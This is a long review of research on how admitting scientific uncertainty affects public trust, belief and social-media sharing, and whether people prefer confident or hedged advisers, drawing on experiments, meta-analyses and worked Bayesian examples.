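Communicators might soften the effect of a caveat by explaining that uncertainty is a normal part of research. Hendriks and Jucks tested this in Germany with 207 people, nearly all first-year university students. Half read a news article that called the effects of climate change on ocean life uncertain, because laboratory results may not hold in the sea and mathematical models have limits. The others read a version that presented the same findings as firm. Before the article, half of each group read a text explaining experiments and mathematical models, and the rest read about media coverage of climate change.

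The uncertain article made the issue seem much less settled, but on average it didn't detectably change how credible readers found the article or how much they trusted climate science. Among readers of the uncertain article, trust in climate scientists' statements was slightly lower with the explanation of research methods (3.78 out of 5) than without it (4.06), although Hendriks and Jucks had expected the explanation to raise trust.

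The researchers suspected that the explanation had drawn attention to too many sources of error. In a second experiment, all 129 participants read the uncertain article, along with a background text that either presented uncertainty as an expected part of science or exaggerated it. The texts covered either research methods or how experts reach agreement. Neither the framing nor the topic of the background text detectably changed trust.

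Both experiments were too small to settle the question. By a rough calculation, the first would often have missed an average effect of the uncertain article if it was smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, and every effect in the table above is smaller than that. The second had between 26 and 40 people in each of its four groups, so it could detect only larger differences still. Students near the start of a degree may also already expect science to be uncertain.

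A much larger American experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Acknowledging Uncertainty and the Scientific Process Increases Perceived Trustworthiness*, Southwell, Sheff and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,040 people to one of four messages about an imaginary outbreak of foodborne illness. One message gave a reason for the uncertainty, assured readers that uncertainty is normal in such situations, said when new information would come and promised an update. People rated it significantly more trustworthy than messages that focused on the basic facts. It also scored highest on average for how well people felt they understood the investigation and how reassured they felt.

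This is good evidence that admitting uncertainty and promising to report back raise trust in combination, but it can't show that the admission raises trust by itself. A promise to report back on a particular day could make a health agency seem reliable even if it expressed no uncertainty. A better test would include the promise in every message and vary only the admission.

The setting may also explain why an explanation helped here but not in the German study. People know that an outbreak investigation takes time, and the uncertainty will probably shrink within weeks. A reader who learns that climate models have inherent limits has no reason to expect the same. Gretton and Mastroianni recommend that health officials point out the positive side of uncertainty where possible, for instance when it reflects a growing body of evidence, which is easier to do when new evidence is expected.

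### Disagreement among experts

Gustafson and Rice compared several kinds of uncertainty in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (2019). Hendriks and Jucks report that, in the text about climate change, saying that experts disagree lowered the source's credibility compared with a control text. Other kinds of uncertainty, such as unknowns that future research might address, did not have this effect.

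People might reasonably react more strongly to disagreement than to an error range. In the invented example of walking and blood pressure, a research team reported a fall of 6 points, with a range from 2 to 10. Suppose instead that one laboratory reports a fall of 2 points and another reports a fall of 10. The numbers cover the same span, but the team that publishes a range seems to know the limits of its own measurement, while the two laboratories contradict each other. At least one of them must be far from the true value, and readers without training can't tell which.

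People may also wonder why experts who see the same evidence disagree, and suspect incompetence or bias. For people who can't judge the research themselves, agreement among experts is one of the few signs that a claim is sound, and disagreement removes it. Disagreement can also make people feel that science has learned nothing, even when each new study has added data. Some loss of trust is reasonable, because real disagreement is evidence that any single expert may be wrong.

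The experiments by Schneider and colleagues don't fit this account. In both April and July, disagreement among experts lowered trust in the COVID-19 estimate no more than a lack of data did. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the label itself may be such a strong signal that people ignore the reason for it. The results may also differ because Gustafson and Rice found that disagreement harmed the credibility of the source, whereas Schneider and colleagues asked only about the estimate. A lack of data and a dispute among experts could both make people doubt a number, but perhaps only the dispute makes the experts look bad. An experiment could test this by asking readers of the same text about both kinds of trust.

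Journalists can also make a disagreement look bigger than it is. Kohl, Kim and colleagues warn in *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty* that news stories sometimes do audiences a disservice by setting a well-supported claim against a poorly supported one. Readers may then think the science is less certain than it is.

### What the reader already believes

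As with ranges, a small average effect on trust can hide opposite reactions from different readers. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in the two experiments reported in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, and could predict which readers would react in which way.

One proposed explanation is that readers compare a message with what they already believe. A caveat would then lower their trust in a message that agrees with them, because it slightly weakens the agreement, and raise their trust in one that contradicts them, because it leaves more room for their own view.

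In the first experiment, in September 2023, 601 participants in the United States rated the safety of COVID-19 vaccines on a scale from 1 to 6. They then read a statement from an unnamed scientific institute, which said either that the vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, or that they were not. For half the participants, the statement added that this conclusion was uncertain because data were missing. The researchers chose the topic because real studies had reached both conclusions.

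They then scored how well the statement fitted each person's beliefs. Someone who rated vaccine safety at 5 received a score of 5 if they read that there was no link, or a reversed score of 2 if they read that there was one. People rated their trust in the information and in the institute on scales from 1 to 5.

Without the caveat, people trusted statements that agreed with their views much more than statements that didn't. Trust in the information was 0.58 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of closer agreement. With the caveat, this difference fell to 0.24 standard deviations.

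In the second experiment, in January 2024, 1,001 Americans said whether they believed extreme weather events had become more frequent since 1900. The institute then reported that hurricanes had or had not become more frequent in the United States, with or without a caveat about research methods. This time the link between belief and trust nearly disappeared with the caveat, dropping from 0.50 to 0.10.

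For example, two hypothetical readers, Nora and Paul, both read that hurricanes have become more frequent. Nora thinks extreme weather has become more common, and Paul thinks it hasn't.

- For Nora, the statement fits her beliefs better than average, by one standard deviation. Without the caveat, the published results imply that she would rate the information at about 4.0 out of 5. With the caveat, the claim she agrees with sounds shakier, and her rating falls to about 3.6.
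- For Paul, the statement fits his beliefs worse than average by the same amount. Without the caveat he would rate it at just over 3.0. With the caveat, the institute admits that he could be right, and his rating rises to just over 3.4.

If the institute had instead reported no increase in hurricanes, the caveat would lower Paul's trust and raise Nora's. Dries and colleagues found this reversal in their second experiment. It is their best evidence that a caveat's effect depends on whether the finding fits the reader's belief, rather than on the belief itself. Without the reversal, it could be that climate change sceptics like caveats more than other people do. However, the effects were stronger among people who doubted the increase, so the belief itself seems to matter somewhat too.

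The vaccine experiment supports the theory less fully. The caveat had the predicted effect when the statement denied a link with Bell's palsy, but not when it reported one. Dries and colleagues point out that fewer people with extreme views happened to read the statement reporting a link, and that the experiment was too small to analyse the two statements separately.

The loss of trust in the institute was also limited in that experiment. It was clear only among people whose beliefs matched the statement almost perfectly, with scores above about 5.5 out of 6, whereas the gain appeared among everyone scoring below about 3. An institute that wants to keep the trust of sceptics might therefore find caveats worthwhile, but they offer little benefit and some risk with an audience that already agrees.

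In the hurricane experiment, people also rated how far the statement agreed with their own view. As the theory predicts, the caveat made statements seem further from the views of people who shared their conclusion and closer to the views of people who didn't. This helps to explain the result. People like Paul may dislike the institute less because it is less sure of something they think is false, rather than because they value its honesty.

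### Trust and belief can move apart

Dries and colleagues found that readers could trust a message less without believing it less. Caveats had little overall effect on what people believed afterwards. Where they did have an effect, people's beliefs shifted towards the doubt, even when this took them away from their earlier opinion.

People who thought the vaccines were safe had less trust in the statement that there was no link with Bell's palsy when it included a caveat. Even so, they accepted the doubt it expressed and became more likely to think there was a link. The researchers advise caution about this second finding, since some participants may have treated the question about belief as a test of whether they had read the text.

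These findings count against the worry that caveats drive opposing camps further apart, because trust ratings moved closer together. But older experiments have found polarisation. In one that Dries and colleagues cite, Nan and Daily (2015) showed people scientific disagreement about vaccines. Supporters then thought vaccines were more effective, and opponents thought they were less so. Text that presents both sides of a dispute lets each camp pick out the side it already favours, whereas a caveat about missing data offers no opposing conclusion.

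Earlier studies also differ on whether the effect on trust depends on what people already believe. Joslyn and LeClerc found that ranges around climate projections slightly raised trust among people who didn't believe that temperatures were rising, but not among people who did. Van der Bles and colleagues found no such dependence in their experiments on statistics, possibly because their figures didn't contradict anyone's beliefs. People can accept that net migration was 101,000 and still oppose immigration, but someone who thinks vaccines are dangerous can't so easily accept that they have no link to a disease.

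For the 2025 experiments, Dries and colleagues deliberately recruited many people with opposing views. In the hurricane experiment, they aimed for 40% of participants to be people who didn't believe in climate change. This makes the effect easier to detect, but a real audience may contain far fewer sceptics. The institute was also unnamed, and readers who already like or distrust a named agency may interpret its caveats in the light of that opinion.

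### Tolerance for uncertainty

Readers also differ in how much uncertainty they want to hear about. Ratcliff and Wicke found that including scientific uncertainty in an article made the news and the scientists more credible to people who like such information and less credible to those who don't. Knowledge of research may matter too. Shi, Rothman and colleagues (2023) found that conflicting information about mammography made scientists less credible only to people with little understanding of research. Dries and colleagues summarise both results.

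In *Too sure or not sure enough?*, Strydhorst and Landrum (2026) looked for such differences in a field with little political conflict. They showed Americans extracts from journalism about neuroimaging, which measures brain activity with scanners. One version presented the field as full of uncertainty, and the other as certain enough to be close to reading minds. The results added to the mixed findings of earlier studies, but among people who knew a lot about science, trust seemed to depend on whether the writer's uncertainty matched the reader's own tolerance for it.

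A writer could then lose such readers by sounding too sure or not sure enough. Strydhorst and Landrum describe this analysis as exploratory, so other researchers need to test it in a new sample. As in the Dutch experiment, the confident version was also a bold claim, and some well-informed readers may have objected to the idea of mind-reading rather than to the missing caveats.

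## What pooled studies and field data show

In single experiments, admitting uncertainty has lowered trust, raised it or made no detectable difference. A meta-analysis estimates the average effect by combining the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This can reveal small effects, but it can't correct flaws that the experiments share, such as having most participants read invented texts. Records of ordinary behaviour, such as which posts people share on social media, are more realistic but weaker evidence about causes.

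### Trust in the source across 28 experiments

In 2026, Dries and colleagues pooled 28 experiments that compared trust in the source of a message with and without a statement of uncertainty. On average, stating the uncertainty neither raised nor lowered trust. Of the 28 experiments, 23 had null results.

Uncertainty may still affect trust in a source in some experiments. Dries and colleagues used a random-effects model, which estimates the average of true effects that can differ between experiments, so gains in some can cancel losses in others. Five of the 28 experiments showed an effect. If uncertainty never mattered, one or two would be expected to show an effect by chance, and by a rough calculation, five or more would do so only about 1% of the time.

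Some of those five results may come from poor designs or from journals' preference for striking findings. Others may be real effects that appear only under certain conditions, such as when a finding contradicts readers' existing beliefs. Dries and colleagues searched for such conditions by comparing subgroups of experiments and found none. But the analysis was exploratory, and dividing 28 experiments into subgroups left few in each.

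The sources in these experiments were also mostly fictitious, so the results may not apply to real agencies, which have supporters and critics. According to *How to reliably report uncertain data. A scientific meta-analysis* (2026), a summary of the paper in the trade magazine Reporterzy.info, 27 of the 28 experiments used fictitious texts, and 15 didn't name a specific author.

*CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (*Science*, 2026), a study of the main US public health agency, reports that messages framed around uncertainty raised doubt, reduced people's intention to get vaccinated and increased science denial. This is compatible with the meta-analysis, because doubting a vaccine and distrusting the agency that describes it are different outcomes. A null effect on trust in the source therefore doesn't guarantee that a message is harmless.

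Another limitation is that almost all the experiments measured trust immediately after people read the text, according to Reporterzy.info. Someone who forgives one caveat might lose patience with an agency that adds one every week, or might come to respect its consistency. For similar reasons, Gretton and Mastroianni recommend measuring long-term reactions as well as immediate ones.

The magazine also tells journalists that numbers calm readers and vague words make them anxious. The meta-analysis weakly supports this advice, because sixteen of the studies expressed uncertainty only in words and nine combined words with numbers, leaving very few that could show the effect of numbers alone. The experiments that directly compared a range with a vague sentence provide better evidence.

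### The choice of comparison message

An experiment measures the difference in how people react to two messages, so its result depends on both. Suppose researchers want to test the sentence "A daily half-hour walk may lower blood pressure by 6 points." They could compare it with any of these sentences.

| Comparison message | Wording |
|---|---|
| Silent about uncertainty | "A daily half-hour walk lowers blood pressure by 6 points." |
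| Openly certain | "Scientists have proved beyond doubt that a daily half-hour walk lowers blood pressure by 6 points." |
| Already uncertain | "A daily half-hour walk lowers blood pressure by about 6 points." |

Most scientists want to know whether adding a hedge reduces trust in them, and researchers can test this by comparing the hedged claim with the silent version, which mentions neither certainty nor uncertainty. If they use the openly certain version instead, they can't tell whether a difference in trust comes from the hedge or from the words "proved beyond doubt". Some readers will find those words impressive and others will find them suspicious, so the comparison could make hedging look either worse or better than it is. The Dutch experiment that compared a cautious doctor with a boastful one had this problem.

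The measured effect is probably too small because both groups read a sentence that expressed some doubt, and the two versions differed only slightly in their level of uncertainty.

Reporterzy.info reports that 18 of the 28 experiments had this last problem, with control texts that contained words such as "about" or "maybe". In nine of the 28, the researchers changed something besides uncertainty, such as how complex the text was. Only seven experiments had neither flaw.

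The overall null result could therefore be an artefact of weak comparisons. To check this, Dries and colleagues analysed the seven cleaner experiments separately and again found no overall effect. But an average of seven experiments is usually imprecise, so a small effect in either direction remains possible.

Some readers assume that "6 points" is approximate even when the text doesn't mention uncertainty, so a control text that leaves it out isn't fully neutral. Experimenters can check for this by asking the control group how certain the figure seems.

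### Separate effects on credibility and attitudes

In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) pooled 43 articles containing 71 studies with 62,895 participants. They examined credibility separately from attitudes, or how favourably people view the subject of the message, such as a vaccine or a climate policy, because a scientist may keep an audience's trust without persuading it.

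Guo and colleagues also separated three kinds of uncertainty. Their "epistemic uncertainty" category mainly covers deficient uncertainty, an admitted gap in knowledge, but also includes general reminders that science is provisional. The table shows average effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. An asterisk marks an effect that chance could explain.

| Kind of uncertainty | Effect on credibility | Effect on attitudes |
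|---|---|---|
| Gaps and limits in knowledge | +0.09 (0.00 to 0.17) | −0.05* (−0.21 to 0.10) |
| Technical uncertainty | −0.06* (−0.13 to 0.02) | −0.15 (−0.24 to −0.07) |
| Consensus uncertainty | −0.08* (−0.19 to 0.02) | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.00) |

All of these effects are tiny. With a *d* of 0.09, a randomly chosen reader of a message that admits a gap would, about 52.5% of the time, give a higher credibility rating than a randomly chosen reader of the plain message. For the largest effect in the table, the 0.15 drop in attitudes, the reader of the plain message would have the more favourable attitude about 54% of the time.

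Effects this small also help explain why so many single experiments find no effect. Half the studies that Guo and colleagues pooled had 380 participants or fewer. By a rough calculation, an experiment with 380 people in two equal groups would detect a true effect of 0.09 only about one time in seven. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,900 people in each group.

The finding that admitting gaps increases credibility is the most welcome one for scientists, but it is uncertain because its confidence interval starts at zero. Guo and colleagues also combined the credibility of the source with that of the information, so the average could hide a larger gain in the scientist's credibility and a loss in the claim's. In Schneider and colleagues' experiments on evidence labels, for example, mentioning a lack of data clearly lowered trust in a COVID-19 estimate.

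Guo and colleagues suggest that readers attribute gaps in knowledge to the complexity of nature but blame scientists for measurement error and disagreement. They call this explanation preliminary, and it isn't obviously right. Readers could just as well blame a scientist for running too small a study and excuse a margin of error that no instrument could avoid.

Attitudes became slightly less favorable when the message gave a range or probability (technical uncertainty) or described disagreement, but credibility didn't detectably change. Readers may think the scientists are honest but find the case less convincing. The result for technical uncertainty comes from only three studies. None of the three kinds of uncertainty detectably changed what people intended to do, such as getting vaccinated.

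As in the single experiments on ranges, some readers may have overlooked the uncertainty. On average, technical uncertainty made the science seem only 0.13 standard deviations less certain, compared with 0.41 for disagreement among experts. Uncertainty also had slightly less effect on how certain the science seemed in longer texts, perhaps because a caveat is easier to miss in them.

The average effect also differed by topic and country. Uncertainty lowered credibility by 0.08 in studies on health but had no detectable effect in studies on technology or the environment. It lowered credibility by 0.15 in countries that score high on discomfort with uncertainty and had almost no effect elsewhere. The effects of culture and topic are hard to separate, because most of the samples from the high-scoring countries come from the twelve-country experiment by Kerr and colleagues, which was about COVID-19.

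Another weakness is that Guo and colleagues had to leave out 23 articles, more than half as many as they included, because they couldn't get the necessary statistics. They found no sign of publication bias, the tendency of null results to stay unpublished, in the studies they included. But researchers often report null results in less detail than positive ones, so the missing articles may not be typical.

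### Why the reviews seem to disagree

In an earlier review, from 2020, Gustafson and Rice gave scientists more optimistic advice about ranges. They examined 48 articles, with 68 experiments and 38,947 participants, and concluded that technical uncertainty, which includes ranges, had only positive or null effects. They found 17 articles in which consensus uncertainty had a negative effect and none in which it had a positive one. For deficient uncertainty, six articles reported positive effects and seven reported negative effects.

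This seems to clash with the drop in attitudes that Guo and colleagues found for technical uncertainty, and with their null result for the effect of consensus uncertainty on credibility. Much of the clash comes from how Gustafson and Rice combined the studies. They sorted results into positive, negative and null instead of calculating an average effect, so a small loss that wasn't statistically significant counted as no effect, however many experiments found it.

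This can mislead. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their experiments on ranges, they found a small fall in trust in the number, but Gustafson and Rice attributed all the negative effects in that article to the vague wording. Their method was bound to miss a loss of this size in small experiments.

The reviewers also classified the same words differently. Guo and colleagues counted "it could be somewhat higher or lower" as technical uncertainty, because it describes possible error around an estimate. Gustafson and Rice counted van der Bles and colleagues' version of this sentence as deficient uncertainty. Since vague sentences lower trust more than ranges do, counting them as technical uncertainty makes that category appear more damaging to trust.

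The studies also measured different outcomes. Gustafson and Rice counted any significant fall in belief, credibility or intention to follow a message's advice as negative, and also recorded how certain the science seemed. Only four of the 17 articles with negative effects of consensus uncertainty list a loss of credibility. In seven, the only negative effect was that readers felt less certain or thought the experts were less certain. Readers who conclude that a matter is less settled after learning that experts disagree have understood the message.

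Their own summary of the studies includes an exception to the conclusion about technical uncertainty. In Johnson and Slovic's work, ranges raised trust in the source but lowered its perceived expertise.

Iordanou, Antoniou and De Vos (2026), in *Public Trust in Science*, write that researchers have no agreed definition of trust in science, and that they sometimes use one name for different things and different names for the same thing. Combining measures this inconsistent makes an average harder to interpret, no matter how many people took part.

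Finally, the reviews covered different studies. Thirty of the 71 studies in the 2025 meta-analysis appeared after 2020, and some of those were about COVID-19. Guo and colleagues also excluded economic topics such as unemployment figures. Audiences may have reacted differently to uncertainty during a pandemic, when it affected daily decisions, than to uncertainty about nanotechnology.

After allowing for these differences, the reviews roughly agree about credibility. If expressing technical uncertainty does reduce credibility, the average loss is probably no more than about 0.13 standard deviations, and the meta-analysis by Dries and colleagues gives no reason to expect a large loss of trust in the source. But Gustafson and Rice go too far in advising communicators to express technical uncertainty without fear of negative repercussions, because doing so can slightly reduce trust in the number,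 and perhaps support for whatever the number is meant to justify.

### Sharing on social media

A message can also fail because few people see it. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people share uncertain findings less often. Its main analysis covered 2,162,661 posts on Twitter, now X, by 888,352 users between November 2017 and January 2023. The posts contained phrases such as "new paper" or "study shows".

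Stavrova and colleagues used a language model to rate the certainty of two million posts on a scale from 1 to 7. Other researchers had trained the model on about 2,200 scientific findings whose certainty people had rated. The team then compared posts by the same user, which rules out the possibility that cautious posts spread less only because cautious users have fewer followers. When a post was one standard deviation more uncertain than its user's average, it received about 4% fewer shares.

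In a comparison between users, those whose posts were on average one standard deviation more uncertain received about 10% fewer shares, after adjusting for follower count.

A 4% difference is small, but other language features that researchers have linked to sharing had even smaller effects. A one-standard-deviation increase in moral and emotional language was associated with about 1.6% more shares. Follower count mattered far more. A user with about 720,000 extra followers could expect 66% more shares.

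These data can't show that the uncertain wording caused the difference. Comparing posts by the same user removes stable differences between people, but each user's posts still differ in topic, quality and timing. Someone may write "shows" about a large, solid trial and "may" about a preliminary study in mice. If followers share the post about the trial more, they may be responding to the better evidence rather than the confident wording.

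Stavrova and colleagues adjusted for emotional language but not for topic. In their examples, a post that scored as very uncertain was about whether cannabidiol, a compound from cannabis, may relieve chronic pain. A post that scored as very certain called a court case "a blow to the transgender extremists". The second post might spread because it is political, regardless of its level of certainty.

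Adjusting for other differences can also make an effect look larger. Without adjustments, a post one standard deviation more uncertain received only about 2% fewer shares, half the adjusted figure. Uncertain posts tended to be longer, and longer posts were shared more, which probably hid some of the link between uncertainty and sharing. Differences the researchers didn't measure could also be hiding or exaggerating that link.

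The model's certainty scores are imprecise. When 240 people rated 100 of the posts, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.42 with the model's scores, even though these were the 50 most certain and 50 most uncertain posts in an initial sample and should have been easier than average to tell apart. Random errors in the scores usually make a link look weaker than it is, but systematic errors could create a false one, for example if the scores reflect a post's topic rather than its tone.

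To test causation, the researchers ran an experiment with 292 people. They took ten real posts and had ChatGPT write a more certain and a less certain version of each. In one certain version, ChatGPT wrote that a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic "significantly enhances" amino acid absorption. In the uncertain version, it wrote that the probiotic "might potentially enhance" absorption. Each participant read five certain and five uncertain posts, but never both versions of the same post.

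People were less willing to share the uncertain posts than the certain ones (an average of 2.99 against 3.26 on a seven-point scale). They also trusted the information less (3.91 against 4.38) and expected it to be less useful and less interesting to their followers. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the wording must have caused these differences.

The original post about the probiotic said that a study "shows" that it "may" help, which is less confident than one of the experiment's versions and more confident than the other. Because no group read the original posts, the experiment can't show whether extra hedging puts people off or exaggeration attracts them. A scientist who only changes "does" to "may" should expect a smaller effect than the experiment found.

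### Why sharing differs from trust

In the same experiment, people's willingness to share a post correlated more strongly with how interesting (0.76) or useful (0.78) they expected it to be than with how much they trusted it (0.56). When Stavrova and colleagues analyzed all three together, each still predicted sharing. Trust was the weakest predictor, though the difference between it and the other two could be due to chance.

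People share posts for many reasons, and some have little to do with believing them. A user might share a surprising result as a joke, or a study to criticise it. Others may fully trust a cautious report but never think of sharing it. A hedge could therefore reduce the size of a scientist's audience without reducing trust among the people who read the post. Iordanou and colleagues note that behavioural trust, the willingness to make oneself vulnerable by relying on someone, is particularly hard to measure. Sharing a post is a poor measure of it, because sharing involves little risk for most people.

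Other field data that Stavrova and colleagues cite fit this distinction. Readers of the *New York Times* website recommended comments less often when they contained more uncertain language, and companies' posts drew less engagement when they contained hedges. But members of the US House of Representatives had higher public approval when they expressed more uncertainty in debates. Approval is closer to trust than engagement is, although it also depends on the economy, scandals and other things that may have changed at the same time.

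### Confident and accurate pundits

If confident posts spread further, confident people might gain larger audiences than accurate ones. The Twitter data partly address this, since users who regularly sounded certain received more shares. But Stavrova and colleagues didn't check whether the findings in the posts were true, so they can't compare the rewards for confidence and accuracy. Popularity could also cause confidence, with popular users becoming bolder because their audience rewards them for it.

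Sports and political pundits would make a better test, because matches and elections show who was right. Suppose one pundit calls every result "certain" and gets six out of ten right, while another says "probably" and gets eight right. Researchers could record how many followers each gains after the results are in. They would need to track many pundits over time, because a famous pundit may owe most of their followers to television, and compare predictions of similar difficulty, because anyone can be confident and accurate about a match between a champion and a weak team. Even if the confident pundits gained far more followers, that wouldn't prove that people trust them more, because audiences also follow pundits who entertain or annoy them.

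## Confident and hedged advice when accuracy is unknown

Listeners who can't check an adviser's accuracy may go by how confident the adviser sounds. A sports pundit's followers can check predictions against results, but a patient who gets conflicting advice from two doctors has to choose before any results are in, and may never find out whether the other doctor was right. Relying on confidence is sometimes sensible, but it also gives ignorant advisers a reason to sound sure.

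### When confidence is a useful signal

The name "confidence heuristic" comes from a 1995 paper by Thomas and McFadyen, who used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on several people's choices. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) illustrate the idea with two friends, Ava and Ben, choosing a restaurant. Both would prefer the Thai place to the pasta place, and the worst outcome for both is failing to agree and missing the meal. Ava's sister has eaten at both restaurants, so Ava has good information and Ben has none. Ava will probably speak more confidently, so Ben does well to follow her even if she never mentions her sister.

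This works because the two friends want the same thing and, by a kind of social norm, people usually sound about as confident as they feel. Thomas and McFadyen showed that under these conditions, following the more confident person reliably leads to the best choice for both. They expected the heuristic to matter most when people can't easily put their evidence into words.

Pulford and colleagues tested the idea in three experiments with real money at stake. In the first, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a suspect out of nine photographs. Each student had a computer-made likeness of the suspect, which the partner couldn't see. On most trials, one student had a good likeness and the other had a poor one that resembled none of the nine faces. After talking to their partners, students with the poor likeness picked the right face about 60% of the time. In a pilot study, people working alone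 with the same poor likenesses picked the right face only 7% of the time.

In the third experiment, 76 people compared the sizes of simple shapes. Those with strong evidence persuaded their partners on 85% of trials, and those with weak evidence did so on 10%. The results were almost the same whether the pairs talked face to face or typed messages, so tone of voice and gestures don't seem necessary for persuasion. A quick answer may have been the more important sign of confidence, since the person with strong evidence suggested an answer first on 73% of trials.

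In these experiments, better-informed people tended to persuade their partners, but the results don't show that confidence alone was responsible. Pulford and colleagues varied the strength of the evidence, which could also have changed what people said. In the face task, for example, students could talk about the shape of a mouth. The partners also always had the same interests. The heuristic can fail even then, since people with dominant personalities were somewhat more persuasive in the third experiment when their evidence was weak.

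### What a listener can learn from "I am sure"

In 2008, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun proposed a presumption of calibration, meaning that people assume an adviser's confidence matches their accuracy until evidence shows otherwise. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, contrast this with the confidence heuristic, which they describe as an effortless shortcut that people may use even when they have information about accuracy. Both ideas predict that people will trust the more confident adviser when accuracy is unknown, so only experiments that reveal the adviser's accuracy can distinguish between them.

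An invented example shows how much a listener should learn from a confident statement. Half of all advisers are experts, who are right 90% of the time, and half are novices, who are right 60% of the time. Experts say "I am sure" 80% of the time, novices say it 30% of the time, and both hedge otherwise. Before an adviser speaks, the listener should put the chance that the adviser is right at 75%.

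The table shows what happens with 100 experts and 100 novices who each give one piece of advice.

| What they say | Experts | Novices | Share of advice that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am sure" | 80, of whom 72 are right | 30, of whom 18 are right | 90 of 110, or 82% |
| A hedge | 20, of whom 18 are right | 70, of whom 42 are right | 60 of 90, or 67% |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

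chance that a "sure" adviser is an expert = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

expected accuracy = 0.73 × 90% + 0.27 × 60% ≈ 82%

A listener who trusts the confident adviser more is therefore reasoning correctly. The example understates the value of confidence in one respect, because it assumes that each adviser is equally accurate when sure and when hedging. Real experts know more about some questions than others, so their honest confidence also indicates which of their answers are more likely to be right.

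### Why confidence is cheap to fake

A novice loses nothing by saying "I am sure." Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. In the example, a novice who is right 60% of the time can make a listener expect 82% accuracy by saying this.

If novices start saying "I am sure" as often as experts do, 80 experts and 80 novices will say it. Of these 160 advisers, 120 (75%) are right. The share is also 75% among the 40 who hedge, so confidence no longer indicates accuracy. A listener who still uses the old rule will overestimate the accuracy of confident advisers (at 82%) and underestimate that of advisers who hedge (at 67%). An honest expert who admits doubt then loses credibility because novices are bluffing.

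Whether advisers have a reason to bluff depends on their interests. Ava gains nothing by misleading Ben, since she has to eat the same meal. But as Sah and colleagues point out, many professional advisers earn money when people buy or follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate. Novices who sincerely overestimate their own knowledge make confidence just as unreliable a sign of accuracy as advisers who bluff.

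Confidence can also discourage people from checking. When Sah and colleagues let participants pay for data on an adviser's past performance, people were less interested in buying it the more confident the adviser was.

### The overconfident stock adviser

The best-known evidence that people reward unjustified confidence comes from *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004). In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One gave moderate, reasonably well-calibrated probabilities, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme ones.

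For example, one adviser might give a stock a 70% chance of rising and another might give it 95%. If the stock rises, both called it correctly. But if 70% of such stocks rise, the first adviser's probabilities are accurate and the second's are much too high, even though both made the same number of correct calls.

Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. They also thought he knew more, and in the third experiment his confidence influenced how many correct calls they thought he had made. According to Wake Forest University's press release, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks and were right about equally many, yet two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one.

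Students may also have preferred the confident adviser because an investor can act more easily on "95%" than on "60%", which is close to no advice when a stock can only rise or fall. Sah and colleagues mention a similar explanation, that extreme judgments distinguish more clearly between options. But this can't easily explain why the students thought he had been right more often.

Sah and colleagues also suspect that these students struggled to judge how well calibrated each adviser was. Comparing 24 pairs of probabilities with 24 outcomes takes effort, so people may rely on confidence even when they have some evidence about accuracy. The advisers were imaginary and the students had no money at stake, so they had little reason to make that effort.

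### An unsure adviser and uncertain advice

An adviser can express doubt about their own knowledge or about the event itself. The table shows the difference with an invented forecast of the total points in an American football game.

| | One outcome | A range of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Confident adviser | "The teams will score 45 points." | "The teams will score between 30 and 60 points." |
| Unsure adviser | "I am not sure, but I think the teams will score 45 points." | "I am not sure, but I think the teams will score between 30 and 60 points." |

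*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies of both kinds of doubt, with 4,806 participants. In most studies, participants received advice about an uncertain event, made a forecast and rated the advice. In two, they chose between two advisers.

People rated advisers who were "not sure" lower than confident ones, as the confidence heuristic predicts. But they didn't dislike advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one event was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose, they picked advisers who gave uncertain advice more often than those who gave certain advice.

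The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's summary of the paper, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that participants disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably". This is puzzling because "the home team will probably win" and "the home team is more likely to win" mean nearly the same thing. Perhaps "probably" sounds as if the speaker is backing away from a claim, while "more likely" sounds like the result of comparing two teams, but nobody seems to have tested this.

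The results suggest that a forecaster should avoid opening with "I'm not sure" but can say plainly that several outcomes are possible. They don't show that people will act on such advice, since someone can rate an adviser highly and still ignore them.

### Do people follow advice that comes with a range?

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, measured how people used advice in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. Most of the studies were about sport. In one, fans predicted the total points two American football teams would score, and then saw a statistical model's best guess, such as 45 points. Half of them also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. The fans then chose to submit either their own number or the model's, and earned a small bonus if the number they submitted was close to the actual total.

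The table gives the ten studies that measured such choices. An asterisk marks a difference that chance could explain.

| What people predicted | Participants | Followed the best guess alone | Followed the best guess with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 381 | 32.3% | 35.4%* |
| Basketball | 377 | 18.7% | 25.0% |
| Basketball, one choice for all games | 376 | 10.4% | 17.5% |
| Baseball | 1,076 | 50.6% | 49.6%* |
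| Baseball | 1,222 | 39.6% | 40.5%* |
| Baseball, random advice | 1,233 | 31.1% | 35.4% |
| Baseball, good or random advice | 1,205 | 30.1% | 32.4%* |
| American football | 1,156 | 35.3% | 39.1% |
| American football | 3,842 | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Other people's preferences, 75% range | 1,959 in both rows | 34.8% | 40.6% |
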